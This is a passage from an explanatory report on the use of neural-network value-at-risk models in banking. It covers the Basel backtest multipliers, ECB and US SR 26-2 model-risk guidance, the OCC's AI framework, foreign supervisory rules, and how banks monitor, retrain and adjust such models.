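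The attribution test also excludes some network designs. Ormaniec and colleagues' LSTM calculates VaR directly from past returns. If a bank applied it to a desk's total returns, the model would have no risk factors or valuation engine, so the bank could not produce the model-based daily profit or loss that the test requires. To qualify, a network has to forecast moves in the risk factors, and the bank then has to revalue its positions under those moves.

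### What nine exceptions cost

For approved desks, the bank multiplies the average ES figure over the past 60 days by at least 1.5, which is half the minimum of 3 under the older VaR rules. The multiplier rises with exceptions in the bank-wide backtest and with other weaknesses that the supervisor finds. The table applies the Committee's scale to the $26.6 million calculated above for the example book, leaving out default risk and risk factors with too little price data.

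| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $39.9 million |
| 5 | 1.70 | $45.2 million |
| 6 | 1.76 | $46.8 million |
| 7 | 1.83 | $48.7 million |
| 8 | 1.88 | $50.0 million |
| 9 | 1.92 | $51.1 million |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $53.2 million |

Nine exceptions raise the requirement by 28%, or $11.2 million. The fifth exception alone adds nearly half of that increase, although a correct model has five or more exceptions about one year in nine. At ten or more exceptions, the supervisor may also withdraw permission for the model.

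### The European Central Bank's expectations for machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether they may use internal models. In July 2025, it added a section on machine learning to its guide on how it makes these decisions. Banks had asked for clarification, according to the frequently asked questions published with the guide (ECB, 2025). The ECB (2025) said in a press release that it aims to make sure that machine-learning models are "adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity".

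In the latest edition of the guide, from June 2026, the ECB (2026) removed only material on a credit-risk estimate. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's note, confirms that the expectations for machine learning remain. The guide does not add to EU law, and a bank may depart from what the ECB calls best practice if it complies with the law in another way. However, a bank that ignores the guide still needs permission from the ECB, which wrote it.

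iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), from another consultancy, goes through the section in detail. The ECB's description of machine learning covers models with many parameters, highly nonlinear relationships or a need for large amounts of data. Most of the legal basis concerns credit risk, but the ECB extends the principles to market risk where it can. It expects less if the network only prepares data or acts as a challenger.

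Several of the expectations match the tests in the previous section. Developers should give an economic reason for the inputs and structure, and record the random seeds and, where it matters, the order of the training data. Validators should check whether the results depend on the randomness of training and whether a simpler approach would be enough. They should also review the explanation tools at least once a year. The network whose VaR varied widely across ten seeds would be hard to defend under these expectations.

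The ECB generally treats a bank's first move from a traditional model to machine learning as a material change, so a bank that already has permission would have to apply again. Staff throughout the bank, from developers to the board, need enough knowledge of machine learning to carry out their roles. For highly complex models, internal audit should include a detailed review in its annual plan.

The phrase "adequately explainable" leaves the ECB considerable discretion. The guide accepts explanation tools if the bank documents their limits, and it does not demand a model that people can read directly, whereas Rudin would. The performance test may be harder to pass, because even the best networks have improved so little on simpler models.

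### Where the rules stand in the EU, the UK and the US

The Basel standards took years to reach national law, and their starting dates have moved repeatedly. The European Commission postponed the new market-risk requirements to January 2026, then moved in 2025 to delay them again, to the beginning of 2027. The ECB's guide therefore has one chapter for VaR models under the older rules and another for ES models under the new ones. Some banks have already applied for permission to use their ES models.

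In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also grants permission desk by desk, according to a policy statement that Better Regulation reproduces. In July 2025 the PRA proposed to start its new internal-model rules in January 2028, a year after the rest of the package, partly because it was unclear what the US would do.

The US agencies proposed their version of the Basel III rules in 2023, and banks strongly opposed it. According to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the agencies withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals. The new text has no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, risk teams will struggle to get money and staff for the work.

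The main estimate of the proposal's effect comes from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for the derivatives market, which collected data from the eight largest US banking groups. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that market-risk capital would rise by about 89% if banks used the standardised approach for everything, and by about 30% if they used the internal models that supervisors have already approved.

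ISDA also found that the new proposal reduces the extra capital required under internal models by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). If the 30% increase is what remains after that reduction, the 2023 version would have raised capital by about 73%. ISDA's members would have to hold the extra capital, so they have an interest in a high estimate. ISDA is using these figures to argue for further cuts before the agencies adopt a final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, US banks continue to calculate capital from VaR.

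### The relief of 2020

US supervisors, the ECB and the PRA all protected banks from higher multipliers after the exceptions of March 2020. US supervisors disregarded most of those exceptions. The ECB lowered the part of the multiplier it sets at its own discretion, which offset the automatic increase. The PRA let banks offset the increase by reducing a separate charge for risks that their VaR models left out.

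The Basel standards now allow a similar response. On very rare occasions, when a crisis or regime change causes too many exceptions in accurate models at many banks, supervisors may let the affected desks stay on their internal models. The banks must then adapt their models to the new conditions as quickly as practicable.

One argument for relief is that the exceptions were weak evidence about individual banks, since even the GARCH model that Abboud and colleagues updated daily had about as many exceptions on their test portfolio as the banks had. Another is that higher capital requirements might have led some banks to sell assets while prices were falling. On the current scale, six exceptions would raise the capital requirement for modelled risks by 17%.

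Critics can reply that VaR was too low whatever the reason, and that the multiplier exists to make up for that. Updating also made a difference in the crash, when GARCH had almost twice as many exceptions with outdated data and parameters as with daily updates. General relief treats a bank with an outdated model the same as one with a current model. If banks expect relief in the next crisis, they have less reason to invest in a model that responds quickly.

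There is a stronger case for delaying capital increases than for erasing exceptions from the record. A supervisor could postpone the higher multiplier until markets calm down, but still count the exceptions when it decides whether to renew a model's approval. Exceptions in a crisis are among the few observations of the far tail, so deleting them would remove the evidence that a validator needs most.

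### Is there room for a deep-learning model?

The rules do not exclude neural networks, but some of the detailed requirements are obstacles to using them. The Basel Committee does not prescribe a particular type of ES model and accepts historical simulation, Monte Carlo simulation (random scenarios from an assumed distribution) or "other appropriate analytical methods".

For the desk-level backtest, a bank must calibrate VaR to the most recent 12 months of equally weighted data. A network trained on 30 years of returns does not meet this requirement, and neither does a foundation model trained mostly on other kinds of data. A developer could train only on the past 12 months, but a single series would have only two or three days beyond the 1% quantile.

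The Committee also forbids banks to rescale past returns by volatility at their own discretion if this shortens the period of data they effectively use. Banks may scale volatility up to reflect a recent period of stress, after notifying the supervisor. These restrictions are a problem for filtered historical simulation, which rescales past returns every day and can lower VaR as well as raise it. Using a network to forecast volatility for such a simulation is sensible for setting trading limits, but a bank would struggle to get it approved for calculating capital.

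A bank could keep historical simulation for capital and use the network only for trading limits, but it would then have to maintain and explain two VaR figures for the same positions. The Committee expects both models to share their core design, but accepts differences that the capital rules make necessary, such as equal weighting.

A bank may also find it harder to get permission for an outside supplier's model, because supervisors and external auditors can request access to the model's specifications and parameters, which the bank cannot provide if the supplier keeps the weights secret.

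Networks may be most promising for valuing positions, which involves no forecasting. The bank has to revalue its portfolio under many scenarios and may need up to 63 ES calculations a day. Complex options take a long time to price, but a network can learn to approximate the slow pricing model. The Committee allows simplified valuation if the supervisor considers it adequate. The attribution test then compares the risk model's results with those of the full pricing models on 250 days a year, and each day provides useful evidence. A VaR backtest over the same period would have only two or three exceptions. A supervisor can therefore judge a pricing network much sooner than a network that forecasts the tail.

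### Whether the savings repay the cost

ISDA estimates that for each $100 million of market-risk capital large US banks hold today, they would need $189 million under the standardised approach alone and $130 million with their approved models. This $59 million saving is a reason to have an internal model, but not a reason to make it a neural network, because a bank can get the same saving with historical simulation.

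The additional saving from a better forecast comes mainly from fewer exceptions. If a network kept the example book at four exceptions in a year when the existing model would have had nine, the bank would need $11.2 million less capital. If that capital costs 10% a year more than borrowing the same amount, the bank would save about $1.1 million, or an average of $0.22 million a year if such a year comes once in five. Suppose, for illustration, that building, validating and getting approval for the network costs the equivalent of $5 million a year. To break even, the bank would need a book with the same mix of risks but about 22 times as large, or $2.2 billion.

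Large banks have trading books well above that size, but the calculation favours the network. It assumes that the network would prevent five exceptions, but preventing them is most likely to matter in a crisis, when supervisors may disregard exceptions anyway. It also assumes that the supervisor is as comfortable with the network as with the old model. If the supervisor adds 0.42 to the multiplier because it finds the network hard to assess, the saving disappears. In the EU, an output floor, which limits how much internal models can reduce a bank's total requirement, may also reduce the saving.

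After a period of stress, a bank with too many exceptions also has the cheaper option of notifying the supervisor and scaling up the volatility of the affected risk factors. This raises VaR and makes further exceptions less likely. Apart from the multiplier's effect, capital would hardly change, because both current ES figures in the formula would rise together. The capital saving alone could justify seeking approval for a network only if the network did clearly better than this adjustment.

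## What supervisors' guidance on model risk asks of banks

A bank that uses a network only to set trading limits does not need a supervisor's permission, but the network still falls under supervisors' guidance on model risk. That guidance covers all of a bank's models, including those that score loan applicants or detect fraud. The capital rules contain numerical tests, and a desk that fails one can lose the use of its model. The guidance describes how a sound bank builds, checks and controls its models, but mostly leaves the tests and thresholds to the bank. The US guidance, for instance, sets no maximum for the spread between seeds, so a bank with a $0.9 million spread between ten seeds has to choose its own maximum and be ready to defend it.

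### The US guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their earlier guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that contained it. It divided validation into three parts, which remain today: checking that the model's design is sound, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring the model in use.

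SR 11-7 had much of the effect of a rule, although it was not law. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts, reports that banks spent substantial sums on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

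### What changed in April 2026

The replacement, SR 26-2, is shorter and narrower. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that produces numerical estimates from data and is based on a theory from statistics, economics or finance. The word "complex" is new, and methods based only on mathematical theories no longer qualify as models. The definition also excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software not based on such a theory.

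An LSTM that turns 250 daily returns into a 99% VaR clearly meets this definition. Some standard models are less clear cases, such as log-HAR, which has four coefficients and fits in a spreadsheet. If log-HAR is the fallback for days when the network fails, a bank would be unwise to decide that it is too simple to count as a model, because the bank would then be relying on an unvalidated model when markets were at their worst.

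The amount of work a model requires depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. The example book is a small exposure for a bank with $500 billion of assets, at 0.02% of the balance sheet. But a VaR model that sets trading limits helps manage financial risk, and the agencies accept that purpose alone can make a model material.

If a researcher runs the same LSTM only to study volatility, the bank may treat it as immaterial. The bank then needs to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes in its use. Such a change can be easy to miss. For example, if the chief risk officer starts asking for the LSTM's figure before raising a limit, the model is influencing decisions it hasn't been approved for.

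The agencies also ask banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank adds up the VaR of four books like the example book and gets $9.3 million. If each book has its own model, and the models' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about $0.47 million. If all four models use the same volatility forecast and share its error, that figure doubles to $0.93 million, even though each model is as accurate as before. A foundation model that supplies forecasts to many desks would concentrate risk in this way. Aggregate risk here covers only models within one bank, not the danger that several banks with the same model will all sell at once.

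### Independence, theory and outside suppliers

In 2011 the agencies based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". The new version keeps competence and influence, now called expertise and standing, but replaces incentives with enough independence to be objective. Orrick also notes that it puts less emphasis on separate reporting lines and on how banks pay their validators. In the agencies' view, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank is organised.

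This could help a bank where only the development team understands recurrent networks. A colleague who built a different network may find more errors than an independent validator who has never trained one. But a colleague may hesitate to reject a model that the whole team's bonus depends on, and traders would prefer the lowest of ten possible VaR figures. A bank that plans to use the network to calculate its capital requirements has less choice about who validates it, because the Basel standards require validators to be independent of the development process.

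The guidance on theory has become more favourable to neural networks. No financial theory explains why an LSTM should have five neurons rather than fifty, but the agencies now accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could therefore support an LSTM by comparing it with Log-HAR, without explaining its individual forecasts. The ECB, however, expects machine-learning models used for capital calculations to be adequately explainable.

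Benchmarking against Log-HAR gives better evidence than SHAP because it can reveal that a forecast is wrong, which SHAP cannot do. But two models trained on the same calm years may produce similar forecasts that are both too low.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but the agencies allow earlier use when the business need is urgent. If volatility triples and the existing VaR model keeps failing, a bank might introduce a new network within days. It should then tell the people who rely on the network about its limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Until the validators have finished, the bank could let the new network lower the example book's trading limit but not raise it.

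The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier withholds code and data. When a bank customises the model, its validators should also examine the changes. If a bank fine-tunes TimesFM to produce a 1% quantile, as Goel and colleagues did, it has to document and justify that work, and cannot rely on the supplier's tests of the original model.

### The size threshold and the limits on criticism

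The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the previous figure was $1 billion. A smaller bank may also need the guidance if it has many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking. A $20 billion bank that uses an LSTM to control a derivatives desk would be an obvious example.

The agencies state that, for banks of every size, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from insufficient management of model risk.

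The statement changes less than it seems to, because since 2021 an OCC regulation has barred the agency's examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance. Examiners may still cite guidance to illustrate sound practice, but a criticism has to identify a specific practice or condition that could, for example, damage the bank's safety and soundness or harm consumers.

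Suppose a bank never compared its VaR network with a simpler model. An examiner cannot object just because SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking. But if the network had nine exceptions last year, nobody investigated them and the traders have since doubled their positions, the examiner can criticise the bank for taking risks it does not understand, and can cite the missing comparison as part of the evidence.

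### Generative models and the doubtful cases

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", but do not define either term. Generative AI usually means models that produce new content, such as text or images, and agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The table shows how the exclusion applies to systems that a market-risk department might use.

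| System | Output | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained to forecast VaR | One quantile | Covered |
| TimesFM fine-tuned for VaR | Several quantiles | Probably covered |
| Foundation model that simulates future returns | Many possible paths | Doubtful |
| Generative adversarial network | Artificial market scenarios | Doubtful |
| Language-model agent that retrains the LSTM | Code and decisions | Agent excluded, LSTM covered |

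Time-series foundation models could reasonably be classed as generative. Like language models, many of them learn from a huge collection of sequences to predict what comes next. Some forecast by generating possible futures and counting how often each outcome occurs. The agencies' reason for the exclusion also applies, since the models Brini tested came out only in 2024 and 2025 and their makers have kept revising them.

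The opposing argument is based on how the bank uses the output. A VaR forecast is a quantitative estimate, and a bank can backtest it in the same way whether it comes from TimesFM or from GARCH. Banks have also long simulated returns from GARCH models, so simulation does not make a method generative AI. If it did, a developer could take a network outside the guidance by replacing its quantile layer with one that produces random paths, even if the resulting VaR were the same.

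A scenario generator is harder to bring within the guidance. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content. An adversarial network that produces artificial returns fits this description closely. But the agencies' definition of a model includes a "system", and the generator is part of a system that produces a VaR figure. If the generator's scenarios are too mild, VaR will be too low, which does the same harm as an underestimate from a GARCH model.

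The argument from use is stronger, at least when the output is a risk forecast. Excluding a model from the guidance would in any case save the bank little legitimate work, because the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes the same point. If a foundation model is excluded, the bank might send it to a general AI committee whose members know about privacy and chatbots but have no experience of backtesting VaR.

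The agencies could settle the question. In April they promised a request for information (a formal invitation to comment) on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC expected it "in the near future", and in mid-May Orrick (2026) still described it as planned. It had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

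The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer to machines that surpass people. The legal definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, so the term covers even an LSTM with about 330 weights.

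The framework matters less for that LSTM than for a language-model agent. According to a footnote, the April guidance's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models. The framework's sixteen components include permitted use, model risk, data, outside suppliers, testing and internal audit.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's approach to model risk. Under this approach, some principles of model risk management may also be useful for generative and agentic systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, the randomness of its output and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models. A foundation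 model on a supplier's server could raise all of these issues. A bank that considers such a model generative, and therefore outside the April guidance, would still face many of the same questions from an OCC examiner.

The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Its factors include the financial impact of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how well people can explain its output. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and its authority to act, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

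The same VaR network could therefore belong in different tiers, depending on how the bank uses it. If its figure appears only in a daily report, an error may do little harm. The risk is greater if the figure sets the traders' limit, though a risk manager who approves the limit each morning can catch an implausible value. If software sells positions automatically whenever VaR exceeds the limit, a false alarm could cause losses within minutes, and the bank might not be able to buy the positions back at the same price. SR 26-2 accounts for these differences through materiality, but it also treats complexity as a source of risk in its own right. A bank needs to consider both, because reviewers can miss errors in a complicated network however closely they supervise its use.

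Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway, since they now know what examiners may ask. By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

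### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors elsewhere have set a wider scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to firms with permission to use an internal model to calculate capital requirements, but covers all their models, not only the approved ones. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can include generative AI.

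Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed a revision of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective May 2027. The guideline also covers insurers and explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore put separate guidelines for AI out for consultation in November 2025. Under the proposal, institutions would judge the materiality of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

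| | Who and what it covers | Legal force | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion; complex quantitative models, but not generative or agentic AI | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no criticism | An option alongside benchmarking |
| UK, SS1/23 | Firms with an approved internal model; all their models | Supervisory expectations; firms assess themselves and plan how to close gaps | A factor in rating the complexity of AI models |
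| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions; all models, including AI | Supervisory guideline | A consideration that depends on the model's risk |
| Singapore, 2025 proposal | All financial institutions; AI, including generative AI and agents | Not legally binding, but observance can affect the supervisor's view of a firm | One of the controls over an AI system's life cycle |

None of the four texts is a law, but some put more pressure on banks than others. Under SS1/23, a UK bank should make a named senior manager responsible, and it must produce a plan to correct any shortfall. A US bank can depart from SR 26-2 without giving a reason, as long as the result is not unsafe.

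The American dispute over foundation models also matters less because guidance abroad has a wider scope. A bank that trades in London and New York with the same foundation model would have to include it in its UK model inventory, whatever it decided to do in the US. Running two sets of controls for one model would probably cost more than applying the stricter set everywhere.

### Principles or prescription

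The agencies' main argument for principles is that banks and their models differ too much for one set of instructions. For example, a rule requiring annual validation would be excessive for a HAR model whose coefficients barely move, but could leave three of the year's four sets of weights unexamined in a neural network that the bank retrains every quarter. Detailed rules also become targets. If developers know that a network must pass Kupiec's test on one year of data, they can keep trying designs until one passes.

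Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. This is an argument against writing a new rule for each technology. A competent examiner can ask any bank for its stored forecasts, its exceptions and its comparison with a simpler model, whether or not the guidance lists them.

Critics worry about banks that do not want to cooperate. Orrick found that the new text omits SR 11-7's detailed discussions of VaR backtesting, checks of computer code, early-warning measures and cases in which staff overrode a model. Each of these could expose a fault in a VaR network, such as a quantile that a programmer had scaled twice. Validators can no longer cite those passages in disputes with developers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds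 that the old guidance made named people accountable for individual models, and asks who is accountable when an AI agent makes the decisions.

How readily examiners should criticise banks is also politically disputed. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticism. The request concerns risks that AI makes worse, particularly cyberattacks, but the objection applies equally to models.

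Supervision that relies on principles and demonstrable harm is hard to apply to VaR. A backtest can take years to reveal that VaR is too low, whereas a bank learns within weeks if its fraud model misses too many frauds. An examiner who waits for clear evidence about VaR could wait just as long as the backtest takes. Supervisors can leave the choice of network, explanation tool and challenger to the bank, because good choices depend on the model. But independent review before use and a permanent record of every forecast make sense for any VaR model, and an examiner can see on the first day if either is missing. The case for making those two requirements binding is therefore much stronger than the case for restoring all the detail of SR 11-7.

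## Running the model: monitoring, retraining and manual adjustments

If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank can apply an overlay, adjust the model or redevelop it. The Federal Reserve leaves that choice to the bank's policy. The bank needs to write the policy before markets become turbulent, because turbulence leaves little time to agree on thresholds and gives traders a reason to dispute them.

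### The daily and monthly routine

Suppose the bank forecasts the example book's VaR with the median of ten networks and runs Log-HAR with filtered historical simulation as the challenger. Every evening, the software stores both forecasts and compares the day's result with the previous forecasts. The table gives invented triggers, which the desk's risk manager checks each morning. The validators set the outer limits for volatility and seeds as conditions for approving the network.

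| | Normal | Warning | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the past 20 trading days | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| Volatility over the past five days | 0.4% to 2% | Above 2%, up to 3% | Below 0.4% or above 3% |
| Network's VaR against the challenger's | Less than 15% lower, or higher | 15% to 25% lower | More than 25% lower |
| Range of the ten seeds, as a share of their median | Under 15% | 15% to 20% | Over 20% |
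| VaR that sets the trading limit | Network's | The higher of the two | Challenger's |
| Who hears that morning | Desk's risk manager | Also the head of market risk and the validators | Also the chief risk officer |

A single reading at the warning or switch level triggers the response. Only the exception count compares the forecast with an actual loss, but it is slow. The other measures can give a warning before any large loss, though a gap between two models does not show which of them is wrong.

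Tighter triggers produce more false alarms. Even if VaR is correct and exceptions are independent, two exceptions will fall within 20 trading days in roughly one year in three. That rate is acceptable for a warning that has little effect on the traders. Three exceptions within 20 trading days would occur by chance in fewer than one year in 20.

Once a month, the validators look for slower changes. If volatility exceeded 1.5% on a tenth of the training days but on eight of the last 21 days, the inputs have drifted, even if each one is within the permitted range. The ECB also recommends a test that uses every day's result. For each day, the bank calculates the probability the model had given to a result at least that bad. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test needs a forecast of the full distribution, not just the 1% quantile.

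Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a named owner is accountable for monitoring each model, but users and validators share the work. The board should receive reports of significant changes in the models' performance.

### A bad fortnight

The next table shows the example book over ten trading days. VaR and results are in millions of dollars per $100 million of positions. The trading limit is $2.5 million, and the traders hold $100 million or the largest book the limit allows, whichever is smaller.

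| Day | Five-day volatility | Seed range | Network's VaR | Challenger's VaR | Level | Book | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0% | 10% | 2.3 | 2.4 | Normal | $100m | −0.6 |
| Tuesday | 1.0% | 11% | 2.3 | 2.4 | Normal | $100m | −2.9 |
| Wednesday | 1.4% | 14% | 2.6 | 3.1 | Warning | $81m | −1.5 |
| Thursday | 1.7% | 17% | 2.9 | 3.7 | Warning | $68m | −3.4 |
| Friday | 2.2% | 24% | 3.2 | 4.5 | Switch | $56m | +2.0 |
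| Monday | 2.6% | 29% | 3.4 | 5.0 | Switch | $50m | −3.9 |
| Tuesday | 3.1% | 33% | 3.5 | 5.6 | Switch | $45m | +1.2 |
| Wednesday | 3.2% | 34% | 3.5 | 5.6 | Switch | $45m | −1.0 |
| Thursday | 3.2% | 31% | 3.5 | 5.4 | Switch | $46m | +0.8 |
| Friday | 2.9% | 27% | 3.4 | 5.0 | Switch | $50m | −0.5 |

On the first Monday, all the measures are normal. Tuesday's loss is an exception, but one exception triggers nothing. The risk manager checks the data for errors and finds none.

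By Wednesday morning, the challenger's VaR has risen by 29% and the network's by 13%. The network's VaR is now 16% below the challenger's, which is a warning, so the higher figure sets the limit and the traders sell $19 million of positions. Thursday's loss exceeds the network's VaR but not the challenger's.

On Friday, the gap widens to 29% and the forecasts from different seeds differ by 24%, so the bank switches to the challenger model. The head of market risk does not have to argue with the traders about whether the market has changed, because the bank agreed on the rule in advance.

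The network has its third exception on the second Monday. On Tuesday, volatility moves above the training range while the network's VaR levels off at $3.5 million. The developers suspect a ceiling in its output and test the network with larger inputs. Volatility stays outside the range through Thursday and returns to it on Friday, but the other three measures are still at the switch level, so the network stays out of use.

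The exception count reached the switch level on the second Tuesday, two trading days after the challenger had taken over. A bank that watched only the Basel zones would have done nothing, because three exceptions in a year are within the green zone.

From the first Wednesday onwards, the book loses $4.1 million. It would have lost $5.3 million if the network had kept setting the limit. If prices had rebounded strongly, the book would have done better under the network's limit, and the forced sales also have trading costs. The triggers reduce the bank's exposure when it has reason to distrust the forecast, but they do not predict whether prices will rise or fall.

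If a euro-area bank also used this network to calculate its capital requirements, it would have to report each exception within five business days. For exceptions in the bank-wide backtest, the ECB also wants a detailed analysis within a month. The bank may withdraw a report if, for example, incorrect data caused the exception, but not because the market moved unexpectedly or because the bank has since corrected the model.

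### When retraining makes a new model

A bank that retrains its network every week produces 52 sets of weights a year. Its validators test only one of them, but waiting for a full validation of each set would defeat the purpose of weekly retraining.

For ES models used to calculate capital, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) divides changes into those that need the supervisor's permission and those that need four weeks' notice. Switching between historical simulation, a parametric model and Monte Carlo simulation always needs permission. So does any other change that moves the figures far enough over 15 trading days. If a bank's modelled capital depends only on ES, the threshold is a fall of 10% or a rise of 15% on any of those days. The threshold for falls is stricter, presumably because a bank gains from lower capital requirements.

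The regulation exempts minor adjustments for day-to-day maintenance within methods that the supervisor has already approved. Weekly retraining arguably qualifies, because the code and data rules stay the same and only the latest prices are new. Banks refit GARCH in the same way, and few people would call the result a new model. But a validator can check a GARCH refit by comparing its three parameters with last week's, whereas retraining a network changes hundreds of weights and could alter its response to a crash without visibly changing today's VaR.

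The ECB leaves it to each bank to write criteria that separate maintenance from model changes. If supervisors treated each retraining as a change that needs notice, the bank's newest weights would always be four weeks old by the time it could use them. A bank whose model updates itself has to justify that design and prevent the software from automatically making any change that needs permission or prior notice. It also has to check whether a series of small changes adds up to a material one. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) combined the expectations for self-recalibrating models with those for model changes. When the accumulated changes become material, the bank should compare the old and new outputs with actual outcomes.

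One solution is to approve the retraining procedure instead of each set of weights. The validators approve the code, the data rules, the number of seeds and the use of the median. Every weekend, the software trains ten new networks and runs them alongside the old ones on a fixed set of test cases. If the new median is within 5% of the old one on every case, the new weights go live on Monday. Otherwise the old weights stay in use until a validator has investigated.

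This procedure has several weaknesses:

- **Small steps accumulate.** If VaR falls by 2% every week for reasons unrelated to the market, every retraining passes, but the total fall exceeds 10% in the sixth week and reaches 65% after a year. The bank therefore needs a second bound, measured from the last version that the validators fully tested.
- **Chance can trigger the bound.** With seeds that vary as widely as the ten in the validation example, two fresh medians would differ by more than 5% about two times in five. Starting each training run from last week's weights would reduce this noise, but would also carry over old faults.
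- **The bound can block a needed correction.** If the market has become more volatile, the right update may raise VaR by 30%. The bank could accept large increases immediately for trading limits and hold back only large decreases.
- **Calm test cases reveal little.** The new and old networks may agree closely at 1% volatility and disagree widely at 3%, so the test cases have to include extreme inputs.

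The EU's thresholds have a similar weakness. The 15 test days must represent normal market conditions, and the thresholds apply only if the change moves one of the main risk figures by at least 1% on the first day. A retrained network could pass easily and still behave differently from the old one in a crisis. The capital formula also cancels out an equal cut in every estimate of current volatility, so the test may show no effect even if retraining has lowered the VaR used in backtests by a fifth.

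Another solution is to retrain less often, since the network's forecast still responds to its inputs between retrainings. Brini's finding that Log-HAR lost little accuracy when refitted monthly suggests that weekly retraining may add little accuracy in ordinary times, although a network could differ from Log-HAR. In March 2020, however, GARCH did worse with frozen parameters than with daily updates. But even frequent retraining would not have fixed the network's forecasts in the bad fortnight, because the four turbulent days of the first week make up less than 1% of a 504-day training window.

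A bank can also freeze the network and update only the tail. In filtered historical simulation, the list of standardised returns gains an entry every day, so VaR gradually adapts if the network's forecasts become too low. The validators' tests of the network remain valid, and anyone can check the part that changes. However, the adjustment is slow if the list covers 1,000 days. For most banks, this approach seems the best starting point, with a full retraining once or twice a year.

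Supervisors have limited capacity to review model changes. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EBA found that the high number of "material" changes to credit-risk models had strained supervisory resources. Zawya reports that new ECB rules allow banks to introduce material changes to those models shortly after applying, but the rules cover only credit risk.

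### Overlays

A network trained on past prices has no information about an election next Tuesday. If a risk manager expects the result to move markets, the bank can raise the example book's VaR by half, from $2.33 million to $3.49 million, until the day after the vote. With the higher VaR, the traders have to reduce the book to $72 million.

This overlay is prudent because it is made for a specific reason that the model cannot take into account, raises the risk figure and has an end date. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to report results with and without each overlay, have someone independent review it, and define in advance when to reduce or remove it. If a bank repeatedly needs an overlay for the same weakness, it should consider whether the model's design is flawed.

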